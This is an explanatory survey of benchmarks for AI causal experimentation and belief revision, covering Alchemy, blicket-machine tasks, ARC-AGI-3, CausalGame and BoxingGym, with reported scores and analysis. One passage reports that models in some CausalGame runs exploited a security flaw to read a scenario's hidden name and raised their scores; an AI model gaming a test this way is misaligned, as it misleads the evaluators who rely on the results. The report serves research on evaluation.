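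The available actions also have to differ in how much they reveal. In Alchemy, almost any use of a potion reveals something about the hidden rules. Wang and colleagues measured this with an ideal observer, a program that is given the process that generates the rules and updates its beliefs exactly. After each round, they took the logarithm of the number of possibilities it hadn't ruled out. By this measure, their main learning agent's actions revealed a great deal, even though it dipped stones in potions more or less at random and made little use of the results. Scores for information should therefore be compared with those of a player that acts at random. They also make sense only for players that haven't been given the rules. When the researchers gave an agent a full description of the rules, its actions revealed less because it no longer needed to experiment.

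Unless a benchmark limits or penalizes actions, a poor choice does no harm. A player could put every object on the machine separately and get a perfect score without planning. In Alchemy, each experiment uses up a potion, and each round has only twelve potions for three stones. In EST, a player loses one point for every step without the right answer, and the episode ends after ten steps. That limit is fairly generous for nine objects, so the penalty measures efficiency better than the share of episodes solved. Choosing tests well can also make a player more efficient. If an episode is equally likely to have one, two, three or four blickets, testing a single object first yields 0.85 bits of information on average, whereas testing two together yields almost exactly 1.

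Finally, a benchmark needs a separate score for the player's choice of trials. EST gives a further reward that depends on how closely the player's beliefs match those of a reference program that has seen the same trials. This measures how well the player interprets its evidence, so a player that runs useless trials can still score well. Comparing players that reason in the same way but choose different trials isolates the effect of that choice. Xu and colleagues wrote two such programs that both searched for every set of blickets that fitted the results. The one that tested the object whose status was most uncertain solved 84% of episodes, while the one that picked its trials at random solved 34%.

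Another approach is to compare the system's tests with its current guess. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a language model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a set of objects, for 45 turns. The score is the ratio of tests that are incompatible with its guess to tests that are compatible with it, and a low ratio suggests confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for support. This catches a player that keeps repeating A and B, but it doesn't measure how informative the tests are. Suppose a player in the three-object problem guesses that A and C are the blickets, and a test counts as compatible if the guess predicts that the machine will light. Testing A is then compatible and yields 0.97 bits, while testing B is incompatible and yields 0.72, so the less informative test would score better.

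Some evidence suggests that current models can identify causes accurately without choosing experiments efficiently. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Richards, Gopnik and Precup (2026) let adults and language models run their own tests on a blicket machine. Adults usually have trouble with AND rules when they can only watch, but they did substantially better when they could experiment. Some of the best models came close to human accuracy in identifying the causes but often explored less efficiently, a difference that scoring only the final answers would have missed.

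## What do Alchemy and later interactive tests show?

Alchemy lets the system choose its own interventions, but the first agents tested on it, in 2021, performed badly. Wang and colleagues ran tests to find out why, and those tests are still a useful example of how to diagnose a low score.

### Stones, potions and a cube

The three stones in each round differ in size, colour and shape, and a light on each stone shows whether its value is −3, −1, +1 or +15. The player earns a stone's value by dropping it into a cauldron before the round ends. Every round brings new stones and potions, but the hidden rules, which Wang and colleagues call the chemistry, stay the same throughout an episode.

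Each episode has eight possible kinds of stone, which form the corners of a cube. In the simplest case, moving along an edge changes one feature, such as size. A potion always moves stones in the same direction, and potions come in opposite pairs: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. For example, if the red potion turns blue stones purple, the green potion turns purple stones blue. The best stone is worth 15, and stones that match it in two, one or none of the three features are worth 1, −1 or −3. Some edges may be missing, in which case a potion has no effect on certain stones.

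These principles hold in every episode, but the details change. There are eight possible best corners, six ways to assign the three pairs of potions to the cube's three directions, and eight ways to choose which potion in each pair does what. The edges can form 109 patterns. The cube has four possible orientations, three of which make some potions change two features at once. Together, these options give the 8 × 6 × 8 × 109 × 4 = 167,424 chemistries.

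### What one dip rules out

Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, turned the symbolic version of Alchemy into a text game for language models. They include extracts from a game played by Google's Gemini 2.5, which began with these stones:

| Stone | Value |
|---|---|
| small, purple, pointy | −1 |
| small, blue, pointy | +1 |
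| large, purple, pointy | +1 |

A player who knows how the values work can identify the best kind of stone before using any potions. The first two stones differ only in colour, and the blue one is worth more, so blue is better than purple. In the same way, the first and third stones show that large is better than small. The first stone therefore has the wrong colour and size. Its value of −1 means it matches the best stone in one feature, which must be its pointy shape, so the best stone is large, blue and pointy.

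Gemini dipped the first stone in a pink potion, and nothing happened. Either the pink potion produces a feature the stone already had, or an edge was missing. It then dipped the same stone in a turquoise potion, and the stone became large.

At the start, there were 6 × 8 = 48 ways to match the potions with their effects. Turquoise makes stones larger in only eight of these, so the second dip ruled out the other 40. It also explained why the first dip had no effect. Pink is the opposite of turquoise, so it makes stones smaller, and the first stone was already small.

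Gemini wasn't given the rule that potions come in pairs, and it doesn't seem to have inferred it. Its summary after round five still listed the pink potion as having no effect.

Gemini also concluded that turquoise doesn't work on blue stones. If so, the small blue stone couldn't become the best stone just by getting larger. It would have to become purple, then large, then blue again, and its value would fall to −1 before rising to 15. A player who only accepts changes that immediately raise the stone's value would never find this route.

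### The 2021 scores

Wang and colleagues compared two agents, VMPO and IMPALA, which learned by trial and error to earn points, with three hand-written programs. The oracle is given the chemistry. The ideal observer has to infer it, and searches ahead to the end of the round for the best actions. The random heuristic dips a random stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15, then starts on another.

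| Player | Mean score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored about four points less than the oracle, so a player that reasons perfectly loses very little by having to discover the chemistry. One round usually rules out most of the possible chemistries.

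VMPO closed only about 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer, despite training on more than four million episodes. In the symbolic version, it did no better after a billion episodes. Recognising objects and moving around were therefore not its main problem.

### Locating the failure

Potion use shows that VMPO failed to use the information from its dips. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last round than in the first because its earlier dips had revealed which ones it needed, whereas VMPO used about the same number in both rounds.

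Wang and colleagues also checked whether VMPO had learned that potions come in pairs. They wrote two artificial players, one that used this fact and one that didn't, and compared how well each predicted the choices of the other programs and agents. The player that used the pairs predicted the ideal observer's choices better than the other player did, but predicted VMPO's choices less well.

The researchers then gave VMPO various kinds of help:

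| Help | Result in the symbolic version | Result in the 3D version |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to the random heuristic | close to the random heuristic |
| The true chemistry | very close to the ideal observer | a smaller improvement |
| The ideal observer's current beliefs | slightly below the result with the true chemistry | a smaller improvement |
| Extra prediction tasks during training | approaching the ideal observer | a large improvement |

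When VMPO was given the ideal observer's beliefs, it still had to experiment, but the ideal observer interpreted the results. VMPO did well with either these beliefs or the true chemistry, so it could act on this information but lacked the ability to infer it from experimental results.

In the 3D version, the agent benefited much more from this information when it also received the scene as symbols. This suggests that its difficulty was in connecting the information to what it saw, rather than in carrying out long sequences of movements.

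The prediction tasks are the most interesting kind of help, because the agent got no extra information during the test. In training, it had to report how many stones had each feature and how many potions there were of each colour. This was enough for a respectable score in the symbolic version, so the network was capable of learning the game, though it hadn't done so from points alone. Predicting the chemistry helped less, perhaps because it is about as hard as playing well.

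### Planning with a learned model

A year later, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results on the symbolic version with a different kind of system:

1. They recorded a million episodes of random play.
2. They trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from everything that had happened so far in the episode.
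3. Before each move, a search program used the transformer to simulate many possible sequences of actions and their results, and chose the most promising action.

This system has no list of chemistries and no separate record of beliefs. But after a simulated dip, the transformer's predictions take the result into account, so the search can find that a dip with an unknown outcome now leads to better choices later.

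The score depended heavily on how much the system simulated before each move.

| Simulated expansions per move | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 500 | 161.8 |
| 1,250 | 207.1 |
| 2,500 | 220.5 |
| 5,000 | 229.5 |
| 10,000 | 251.5 |

With 10,000 expansions, the system closed about three-quarters of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer, after training on a thousandth as many episodes as VMPO. With 100 expansions, it did far worse than the random heuristic. Both results used the same learned model, so an Alchemy score means little unless the amount of computation is reported with it.

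### Language models play Alchemy

Sawyer and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4o, all of which are now well behind the strongest models. None had trained on the game. Gemini beat the random heuristic, which VMPO had barely beaten, and o4-mini beat it by a smaller margin than Gemini did. Claude and GPT-4o didn't clearly beat it. No model improved significantly from the first round to the last five, although Gemini had less room to improve because it played well from the start.

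Telling the models about the potion pairs, the range of values and the consistency of the rules raised their scores, in three cases by a lot. Scores also rose when the models wrote a summary after each round and played from it instead of the full record. With summaries, every model except o4-mini improved significantly during the episode. Combining the two kinds of help was hardly better than giving the information alone, which suggests that the summaries helped the models discover much of the same information themselves.

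The researchers also changed the chemistry after ten rounds without telling the models. With summaries and some information about the game, Gemini and Claude recovered, while o4-mini and GPT-4o fell to the level of the random heuristic. Without that help, Gemini's and Claude's performance also dropped sharply. GPT-4o had been improving before the change, so learning one set of rules didn't guarantee that it could adapt to a new one.

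In a simpler game called Feature World, the models had to find out which property of an object earned a reward. When that property was a single colour or shape, most models chose objects almost as efficiently as an optimal player. Like VMPO, they had more trouble combining results over a long game than getting informative results. But each condition had only ten episodes of Alchemy, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

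### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out both the rules and the goal of a game without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on general reasoning, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or sometimes undo a move. In one game, an example from *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

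The score for a completed level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the system took, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and a system takes 100, it scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a run after about five times as many actions as the human baseline.

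In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok-4.20 0.1%. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one-fifteenth of the score, so a system that completed only the first level of each game at a human pace would score nearly 7%. These models mostly either failed or played very inefficiently on levels that the designers had deliberately made easy.

Scores were very different by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard test setup. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports 99.9% on OpenAI's own setup, the same figure OpenAI gives in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on an adapted setup, a result also reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC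 Prize's figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
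| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

Changing the setup changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, more than twice the gap between it and Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. A setup can determine what the model remembers, which tools it has and how it plans. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders had already described in a July post on OpenAI's website, cited in *DiG-bench* (2026), how enabling two settings tripled the company's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

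The foundation initially excluded special setups from its official results because their designers can build in strategies for particular games. It had evidence of this from setups that researchers built with three of the public games in mind, which the foundation then tried on the rest. One setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

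This is a good reason to report such scores separately, but the standard setup also affects scores. In March, the model's whole reply carried over to the next turn. By September, the standard setup let the model choose which notes to keep. A model that discovers a rule and then loses track of it would score low because of a memory problem. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted score is better evidence of what a model can do with suitable support. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Claude Fable 5.2's 79% would mix the two kinds of score.

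### Is this causal experimentation?

To play efficiently, a system must learn what its actions do and use that knowledge to reach a goal. Luck can't explain the high scores, because the designers rejected levels that a random player could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Exhaustive search can't explain them either, although it was more practical in an early version. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview in which a system could take up to 96,000 steps per game, and the number of actions only broke ties. This allowed a program to explore a map of game states without learning general rules. The current limit and the squared penalty make that approach much less useful.

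There is also some direct evidence of rule learning. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model did better than humans on 96% of levels and wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games. In one game, it recorded the lengths and orientation of the moving parts and which controls operated them. Marcus considers this impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is.

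The games leave out a central difficulty of causal reasoning, which is working out whether an outside cause produced both an action and its apparent result. Nothing in them changes between the player's actions, so they have no equivalent of the hidden timer that switches on a lamp and a machine together. If a block moves after a key press, the player can safely assume that the key press moved it, directly or through some rule of the game, though the player may misunderstand the rule.

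The ARC-AGI-3 score also combines exploration with carrying out a plan. A player could win quickly because it chose informative tests, or because it correctly guessed from how the game looked that blocks belong in holes. The benchmark has no ideal observer to separate these possibilities. High scores are strong evidence that models can learn the rules of a new, predictable world by acting in it, but weaker evidence that they can design an experiment when the available data are misleading.

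### When the evidence is misleading

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds this difficulty into a text-based game. The player designs a drone by assigning defence values to seven parts, such as the engine and antenna. It can test designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining the choice, and the game tests the design on 1,000 drones.

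In one group of scenarios, a drone's working antenna attracts enemies. Storms destroy some antennas, which makes those drones harder to detect. The player can inspect only the drones that return, and most of these have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna makes the drones easier to find, even though the damage makes it look like a sensible response.

The player can avoid this problem by intervening. It can send out two batches of drones that differ only in antenna defence and compare how many return, which doesn't require inspecting the lost ones.

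Another group of scenarios has a hidden common cause. Drones that fly low fail more often, but the cause is electromagnetic interference, which is stronger at low altitude. According to MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), this trap is based on the nineteenth-century statistician William Farr's belief that altitude protected Londoners from cholera, when the real problem was contaminated water lower down.

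Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 scenarios. When the models could run experiments, their average survival rates were between 59% and 68%.

| Player or design | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Best possible design, depending on the scenario | 78–85% |
| Usual threshold for a win | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, best model | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% |
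| Random experiments, interpreted by a language model | 57.5% |
| Random design | 52.0% |
| Unchanged starting design | 49.0% |

Only 5–7% of sessions received any credit for causal reasoning in the report. Three language models marked the reports and agreed only moderately on the causal criteria. A short report may also leave out something the tested model worked out. But the designs often showed the same weakness. In about 10% of sessions on the antenna scenarios, the model tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one.

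Some of these failures may have been bad luck. If a player sends out ten batches of 20 drones, and two designs have true survival rates of 65% and 75%, the worse design will do at least as well as the better one in roughly 30% of comparisons. The player could reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by making fewer comparisons with larger batches.

Chen and colleagues calculated the 78–85% figure from the true rules, so it corresponds to Alchemy's oracle rather than its ideal observer and isn't a fair target for a player that starts without knowing the mechanism. In Alchemy, the oracle's and ideal observer's scores differed by only about four points out of nearly 300. But in CausalGame, where results are noisy and drones are limited, even a perfect reasoner might fall noticeably short of the best design. Without an ideal observer, nobody can tell how much of the models' shortfall of ten points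 or more reflects bad reasoning.

Two other results are better evidence that misleading data caused problems. When the researchers removed the selection bias, the average survival rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. With the bias present, models that ran their own experiments did slightly worse than models that received all the data at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that biased observations led to poor experiments, which then produced more biased observations.

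The other result came from a security flaw that let models in some runs find the scenario's hidden name, which could reveal the trap. Finding the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points before the researchers fixed the flaw. As with VMPO in Alchemy, the models seem to have been able to use the right idea once they had it. But one model's survival rate rose from 66% to 94%, higher than the stated optimum for any scenario, so better designs may not account for the whole effect.

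The setup also affected survival. Across five models, survival was 60.5% with a simpler method that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 67.4% with a coding framework called OpenCode. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason had no consistent effect.

### Scoring the experiment and the explanation

*BoxingGym* (2025) has ten simulated environments from fields such as psychology and ecology. In a psychology experiment, the system being tested might choose questions for a simulated participant whose behaviour depends on hidden parameters. Each environment is a probability model, so the designers can calculate how much a question or other experiment should reduce uncertainty about those parameters. They can therefore score the system's choice of experiment separately from its interpretation of the result.

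The test measures a system's understanding by having it write an explanation, which a second AI system then uses to make predictions. More accurate predictions earn the explanation a higher score. No judge has to decide whether the explanation sounds causal, but a good explanation can get a low score if the second system misunderstands it. An explanation can also lead to accurate predictions without identifying a cause.

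*BoxingGym* found that models with 32 billion parameters did better than those with 7 billion, and that closed models generally did better than open ones. All the models had trouble both choosing experiments and explaining the results.

### Why the verdicts differ

The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't contradict the poor results on CausalGame and BoxingGym, because the benchmarks make different demands.

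| Benchmark | Does chance affect the results of an action? | Are there hidden causes or biased samples that mislead the player? | What does the main score use as a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | no | no | an ideal observer |
| ARC-AGI-3 | no | no | people playing for the first time |
| CausalGame | yes | yes | the best design, given the true mechanism |
| BoxingGym | yes | no | calculated information gain and another system's predictions |

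A player in a predictable world can learn a lot from one action. When chance affects the results, the player has to decide how often to repeat a test. When the sample is biased, it also has to work out why it is seeing these cases and not others. A model could handle the first kind of problem very well and the others poorly. Models improved in CausalGame after the researchers removed the selection bias, which suggests that this is part of the explanation.

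The age of the models may matter just as much. CausalGame's results, published in July 2026, include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. In March, the best models were also failing at ARC-AGI-3. Testing the newest models on CausalGame, with and without selection bias, would show whether misleading evidence still leads them to wrong conclusions.

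## What must a benchmark add to test belief revision?

Wang and colleagues had to infer their Alchemy agent's knowledge from how it used potions. In EST, the player states its beliefs at every step, so a tester can see them change. Any such change counts as belief updating, but belief revision is the harder case in which new evidence overturns a conclusion that earlier evidence supported. EST requires little revision because its machine is so predictable.

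### What EST records

At each of up to ten steps, the player gives eighteen numbers between 0 and 1. Nine are the probabilities that it will put each of the nine objects on the machine next, and the other nine are its estimates of the probability that each object is a blicket.

Xu and colleagues compare these probabilities with those from a search program, which lists every set of blickets that fits the trials so far and calculates the share of those sets that contain each object. For example, if A and B light the machine together and there are no other objects, the possible sets are A alone, B alone, and both. A is in two of the three, so its probability is 0.67. The player loses up to one point per step for differing from these numbers, and another point for every step without all nine objects right. Getting all nine right earns 20 points and ends the episode.

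Counting sets gives the correct probabilities only if all the sets were equally likely to begin with. If the generator first picks the number of blickets, with one, two, three and four equally likely, each object has a 28% chance of being a blicket. Counting all 255 sets equally gives 36%, because 126 of them contain four blickets and only nine contain one.

Separate numbers for A and B can't record that at least one of them must be a blicket, and neither can the labels in Qiu and colleagues' method for ACRE. The search program also ignores something a player can learn. The episode ends when the answer is right, so if it continues, the player's last answer was wrong.

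### The 2023 results

| Player | Solved after the context panels | Solved by the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.33% | 98.15% |
| Search-Naive | 1.51% | 83.80% |
| DDPG-Re, best trained agent | 13.55% | 46.03% |
| Bayes | 15.60% | 43.03% |
| Search-Random | 1.80% | 34.15% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 26% |
| Random | 0.86% | 1.87% |
| Best agent given pixels | 0.35% | 0.72% |

The human score of 98.15% (53 out of 54) comes from 54 participants at Peking University. GPT-4, now a very old model, played only 100 episodes. The agents that received pixels did worse than random guessing. Their probabilities stayed close to 0.5 for every object, which never produces a complete answer. The 2022 scores aren't comparable with these because they came from different generator settings.

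A player with better beliefs can still solve fewer episodes. Search-Random and the Bayes player both pick their trials at random, but Search-Random uses the search program's own probabilities, while the Bayes player estimates its probabilities with a rough statistical method. The Bayes player solved more episodes. It was already right after the context panels in 16% of episodes, compared with 2% for Search-Random. A correct guess earns as much as a proof, so the share of episodes solved is a poor measure of how well a player interprets its evidence.

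The stated beliefs are more revealing. In an example dialogue with a GPT model, the second context panel shows object 3 alone on a dark machine, which rules it out, but the model names it as a blicket again after the third panel. The fourth panel shows objects 3, 4, 7 and 9 on a lit machine, and the model answers that all four are blickets. It repeats this answer after its first trial. It then tests 3 and 4 together, the machine stays dark, and it drops both. After one more test, it names object 9, the only candidate left. The final answer is right, but the model named object 3 three times after the evidence had excluded it.

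Xu and colleagues don't explain Search-Naive's failures, but the program probably had too few tests. It keeps an exact list of the possible sets and tests one object at a time, so nine tests would settle nine objects. In the example dialogue, however, the four context panels count as the first four of the ten rounds, and the fifth round has nothing on the machine, which leaves the player five trials.

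The rewards fit this count. The random player lost 5.42 points over the context panels and 14.14 over the whole episode. It would lose about that much in ten steps, but about 19 points in fourteen. When Xu and colleagues reduced the task to seven objects with at most three blickets, Search-Naive solved every episode.

People may have had more trials than the programs did. A third of them solved the episode from the context panels, earning at most 20 points each. If each panel had counted as a failed step, the other two-thirds would have lost at least four points each, and the average at that stage could not have exceeded 4.0. The reported average is 5.01, so steps must have been counted differently in the human version. This difference may explain part of the 14-point gap between people and Search-Naive.

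### What a reliable OR machine can't overturn

EST's machine always follows the OR rule and never misfires, so each trial can only rule out possible sets of blickets, never bring one back. If every remaining set contains the red cube, every set that survives later trials will contain it too. Once a player has correctly established that an object is or isn't a blicket, no later trial can contradict that conclusion.

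A belief can reverse if it is less than certain. Suppose each object has a one in four chance of being a blicket, and the machine lights up with A and B, then with A and C, then with A and D. Either A is a blicket or B, C and D all are, and the probability that A is a blicket is about 96%. If the machine then stays off with A alone, that probability drops to zero.

This counts as revision in a weak sense, because the evidence had strongly favoured A. But the player has only given up a probable guess, and still takes the earlier trials to show that each pair contained a blicket. Neither EST nor ACRE requires giving up the assumption behind that inference, that one blicket is always enough.

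### A conclusion that has to go

A second possible rule changes this. Suppose a player assigns a probability of 0.9 to the OR rule and 0.1 to the AND rule, under which the machine lights only when two blickets are on it. Objects A and B each have a 0.5 chance of being a blicket. The player tests A alone, then B alone, then both together.

| Evidence so far | OR rule | A is a blicket | A and B together would light the machine |
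|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A alone: dark | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| B alone: dark | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| A and B together: lit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first trial excludes every case in which the OR rule holds and A is a blicket. The cases in which the OR rule holds and A is not a blicket keep their probability of 0.45. The AND rule keeps its full 0.10, because under that rule one object alone cannot light the machine. A is a blicket in half of the AND cases, so the probability that A is a blicket is now 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.09.

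The second trial raises this to 0.05 / 0.325 = 0.15, even though A wasn't on the machine. Two failures in a row are certain under the AND rule but not under the OR rule, so they make the AND rule more likely.

By now the player has good reason to think that neither object is a blicket and that putting them together will do nothing. When the machine lights, the player has to conclude that both objects are blickets and that their earlier failures were never evidence against this. The player has made no mistakes, so this is a fair test of belief revision rather than carelessness.

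A player certain of the OR rule would have no explanation left, because its first two trials had ruled out both objects. But a player that strongly prefers the OR rule can still recover. If it assigns that rule a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, its probability that A is a blicket goes from 0.50 to 0.01, then to 0.02, then to 1.00.

A machine that sometimes fails can also force a retraction, even if the player knows it follows the OR rule. Suppose a blicket lights the machine only 70% of the time and nothing else lights it. If an object starts with a 0.50 probability of being a blicket, that probability falls to 0.23 after one failure and to 0.08 after two. If the machine lights on the third attempt, the probability rises to 1.00.

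### Do language models give up the OR rule?

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the blicket machine into a text game that could follow either rule. The game has four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The player makes up to 32 moves, such as putting one object on the machine or taking one off, and then says which objects are blickets. A reference program that always makes the most informative move identified them every time under both rules. The language models generally did worse under the AND rule, especially with eight objects.

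Poor exploration was part of the reason. When the models received the reference program's complete record of trials, which leaves only one possible explanation, their scores under the AND rule improved. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the bias as a skewed prior: the models give the OR rule too much probability before they see any evidence. That could explain why they explore badly, but it can't by itself explain errors made with a complete record. As the calculation with 0.99 shows, a strong preference disappears once the evidence leaves a single explanation. A model that still gets the answer wrong must have ignored the right explanation or misread the evidence. In one example, the record showed that object 5 hadn't lit the machine alone but that objects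 2 and 5 had lit it together. GPT-4o wrote that object 2 had also lit it alone, which had never happened, and concluded that object 5 wasn't a blicket.

The researchers then repeated an experiment that psychologists had run with adults and four-year-olds. The learner first sees trials with one group of objects. In the AND version, each object fails alone and one pair lights the machine. The learner then sees new objects on the same machine:

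1. A fails alone three times.
2. B fails alone.
3. A and C light the machine together.
4. It stays lit when B joins them.

These trials fit both the OR rule, under which C is a blicket and A isn't, and the AND rule, under which both are. The answer about A therefore depends on what the learner inferred from the first group of objects. Four-year-olds tended to apply the AND rule they had just seen. Adults and most of the models leaned towards the OR rule anyway.

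GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the bias from human writing, but they didn't test this. They also warn that similar answers don't show that models and adults reason the same way.

Their remedy makes the model write its hypotheses down:

1. The model writes a list of different hypotheses as short computer programs, such as "the machine lights if objects 0 and 7 are both on it".
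2. Ordinary software runs each program on all the trials so far and deletes those that get any of them wrong.
3. The model chooses a move that should eliminate as many of the remaining hypotheses as possible.
4. If none are left, the model writes new ones.

With enough hypotheses on the initial list (the researchers tried 16 to 96), the model did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule. But the prompt limited it to rules that need either one blicket or all of them. The method stops a model from neglecting a kind of rule it has been given, but the result doesn't show that the model could propose a new kind. The method also deletes a hypothesis after one wrong prediction, which would fail on a machine that works only 70% of the time.

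A follow-up study, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and newer models four objects. When the models played, two of the four were blickets. The table shows the share of players who identified both the blickets and the rule after choosing their own trials.

| Player | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
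| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model both had perfect scores under the OR rule, so they would have tied on a benchmark with only that rule, such as ACRE or EST. They differed only under the AND rule. GPT-5 did better there than both DeepSeek's model and the average adult, so the bias is not a fixed feature of language models.

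Under the AND rule, 69% of the adults who ran their own trials identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same trials run by someone else. A benchmark that only shows finished trials may therefore underestimate how readily people, and perhaps some models, give up the OR rule.

### When the rule itself changes

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* introduces a test in which a confirmed conclusion stops being true. The machine starts with an AND rule, so it lights only when A and B are used together. After a set number of successes, usually three, the machine switches without warning to a different rule, such as an OR rule with C as the only blicket. The prompt names both kinds of rule but doesn't mention that the rule can change.

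Without additional software to guide it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received at least one result after the rule changed in 81 of 110 episodes, and it gave the right final answer in 79 of those. Its accuracy fell to 80% in a smaller set of episodes where the new rule required three other objects together. These results are good evidence that a language model from 2025 could abandon a rule it had confirmed several times, at least when the rule plainly stopped working.

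In another 12 of the 110 episodes, the model's last success triggered the rule change, and the model answered without testing again. It had no evidence of the new rule, so leaving these episodes out of the score is reasonable. However, the researchers adopted this scoring method only after noticing the problem in their results.

When a rule changes, Sonnet's original conclusion was correct at the time, and its interpretation of the old trials still holds. In the case with A and B, the conclusion was wrong from the start, and the player has to reinterpret the trials that supported it. A model might be good at detecting rule changes but bad at detecting its own earlier misunderstandings, so a benchmark that includes both cases should score them separately.

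*Failing to Falsify* adds an XOR rule, which requires players to reinterpret early results even though all of them are positive. With two blickets, either one alone lights the machine, but both together don't. A player that tests blicket A and then blicket B sees the machine light twice, as the OR rule predicts, and discovers that OR is wrong only by testing them together. The model has to name both the blickets and the rule each time it guesses, so a tester can see which of these answers it changes.

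### Recording and checking the change

To detect revision, the tester needs the player's beliefs before and after each piece of evidence, including its beliefs about the rule. The final answer isn't enough, because a player that was convinced of the AND rule from the beginning would also end up saying that A and B are blickets. EST collects beliefs about the objects at every step but has no rule to ask about. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) similarly tracks a model's beliefs as evidence arrives over several turns of a conversation.

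To judge those beliefs, the tester also needs the correct probabilities to compare them with, and these depend on the player's starting probabilities. A player that began with 0.99 on the OR rule should answer 0.01 after A fails, while one that began with 0.9 should answer 0.09. The benchmark can tell the player the starting probabilities, let it learn them through practice, or calculate the correct answers from the player's first answers. Otherwise, a low score could simply mean that the player and the designer started from different assumptions.

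A benchmark also needs to vary the order of the evidence. If A and B first light the machine together, then A fails alone, and then B fails alone, the probability that A is a blicket goes from 0.50 to 0.68, then to 0.10, then to 1.00. The order changes the intermediate probabilities but not the final one, as long as the rule doesn't change.

A player whose final belief depends on the order of the trials is giving some of them too much weight because of their position. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures this by moving one strong piece of evidence to different places in an otherwise identical text. It compares the model's stated belief when the evidence comes first with its average stated belief when the evidence comes later.

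Evidence can also be withdrawn. Suppose the experimenter admits after the third trial that she had switched on the machine by hand. The two original failures are then the only evidence about A, so the probability that A is a blicket should return from 1.00 to 0.15, not to 0 or 0.50. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines cases like this, in which a conclusion loses its support.

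*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) suggests that AI agents are bad at revising their beliefs. The agents answered questions about biological data in several versions. When the researchers shuffled the data and renamed its labels, the answers agreed 98% of the time, the same as when an agent was run twice on the same version. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed that something was missing and often gave the original answer anyway. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either.

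A scientist may have good reason to distrust data that contradict established biology. But most of the runs that ended with the original answer contain no mention of such a conflict, so this distrust probably isn't the main explanation. Made-up blickets avoid the problem because a player has no outside knowledge about them.

These agents also show why a benchmark should compare what a player says with what it does. After the third trial with A and B, a player that wants to light the machine should put both objects on it. If it says the machine follows the AND rule but then tries A alone, its stated belief isn't guiding its actions. A tester who recorded only the statement would count it as a successful revision.

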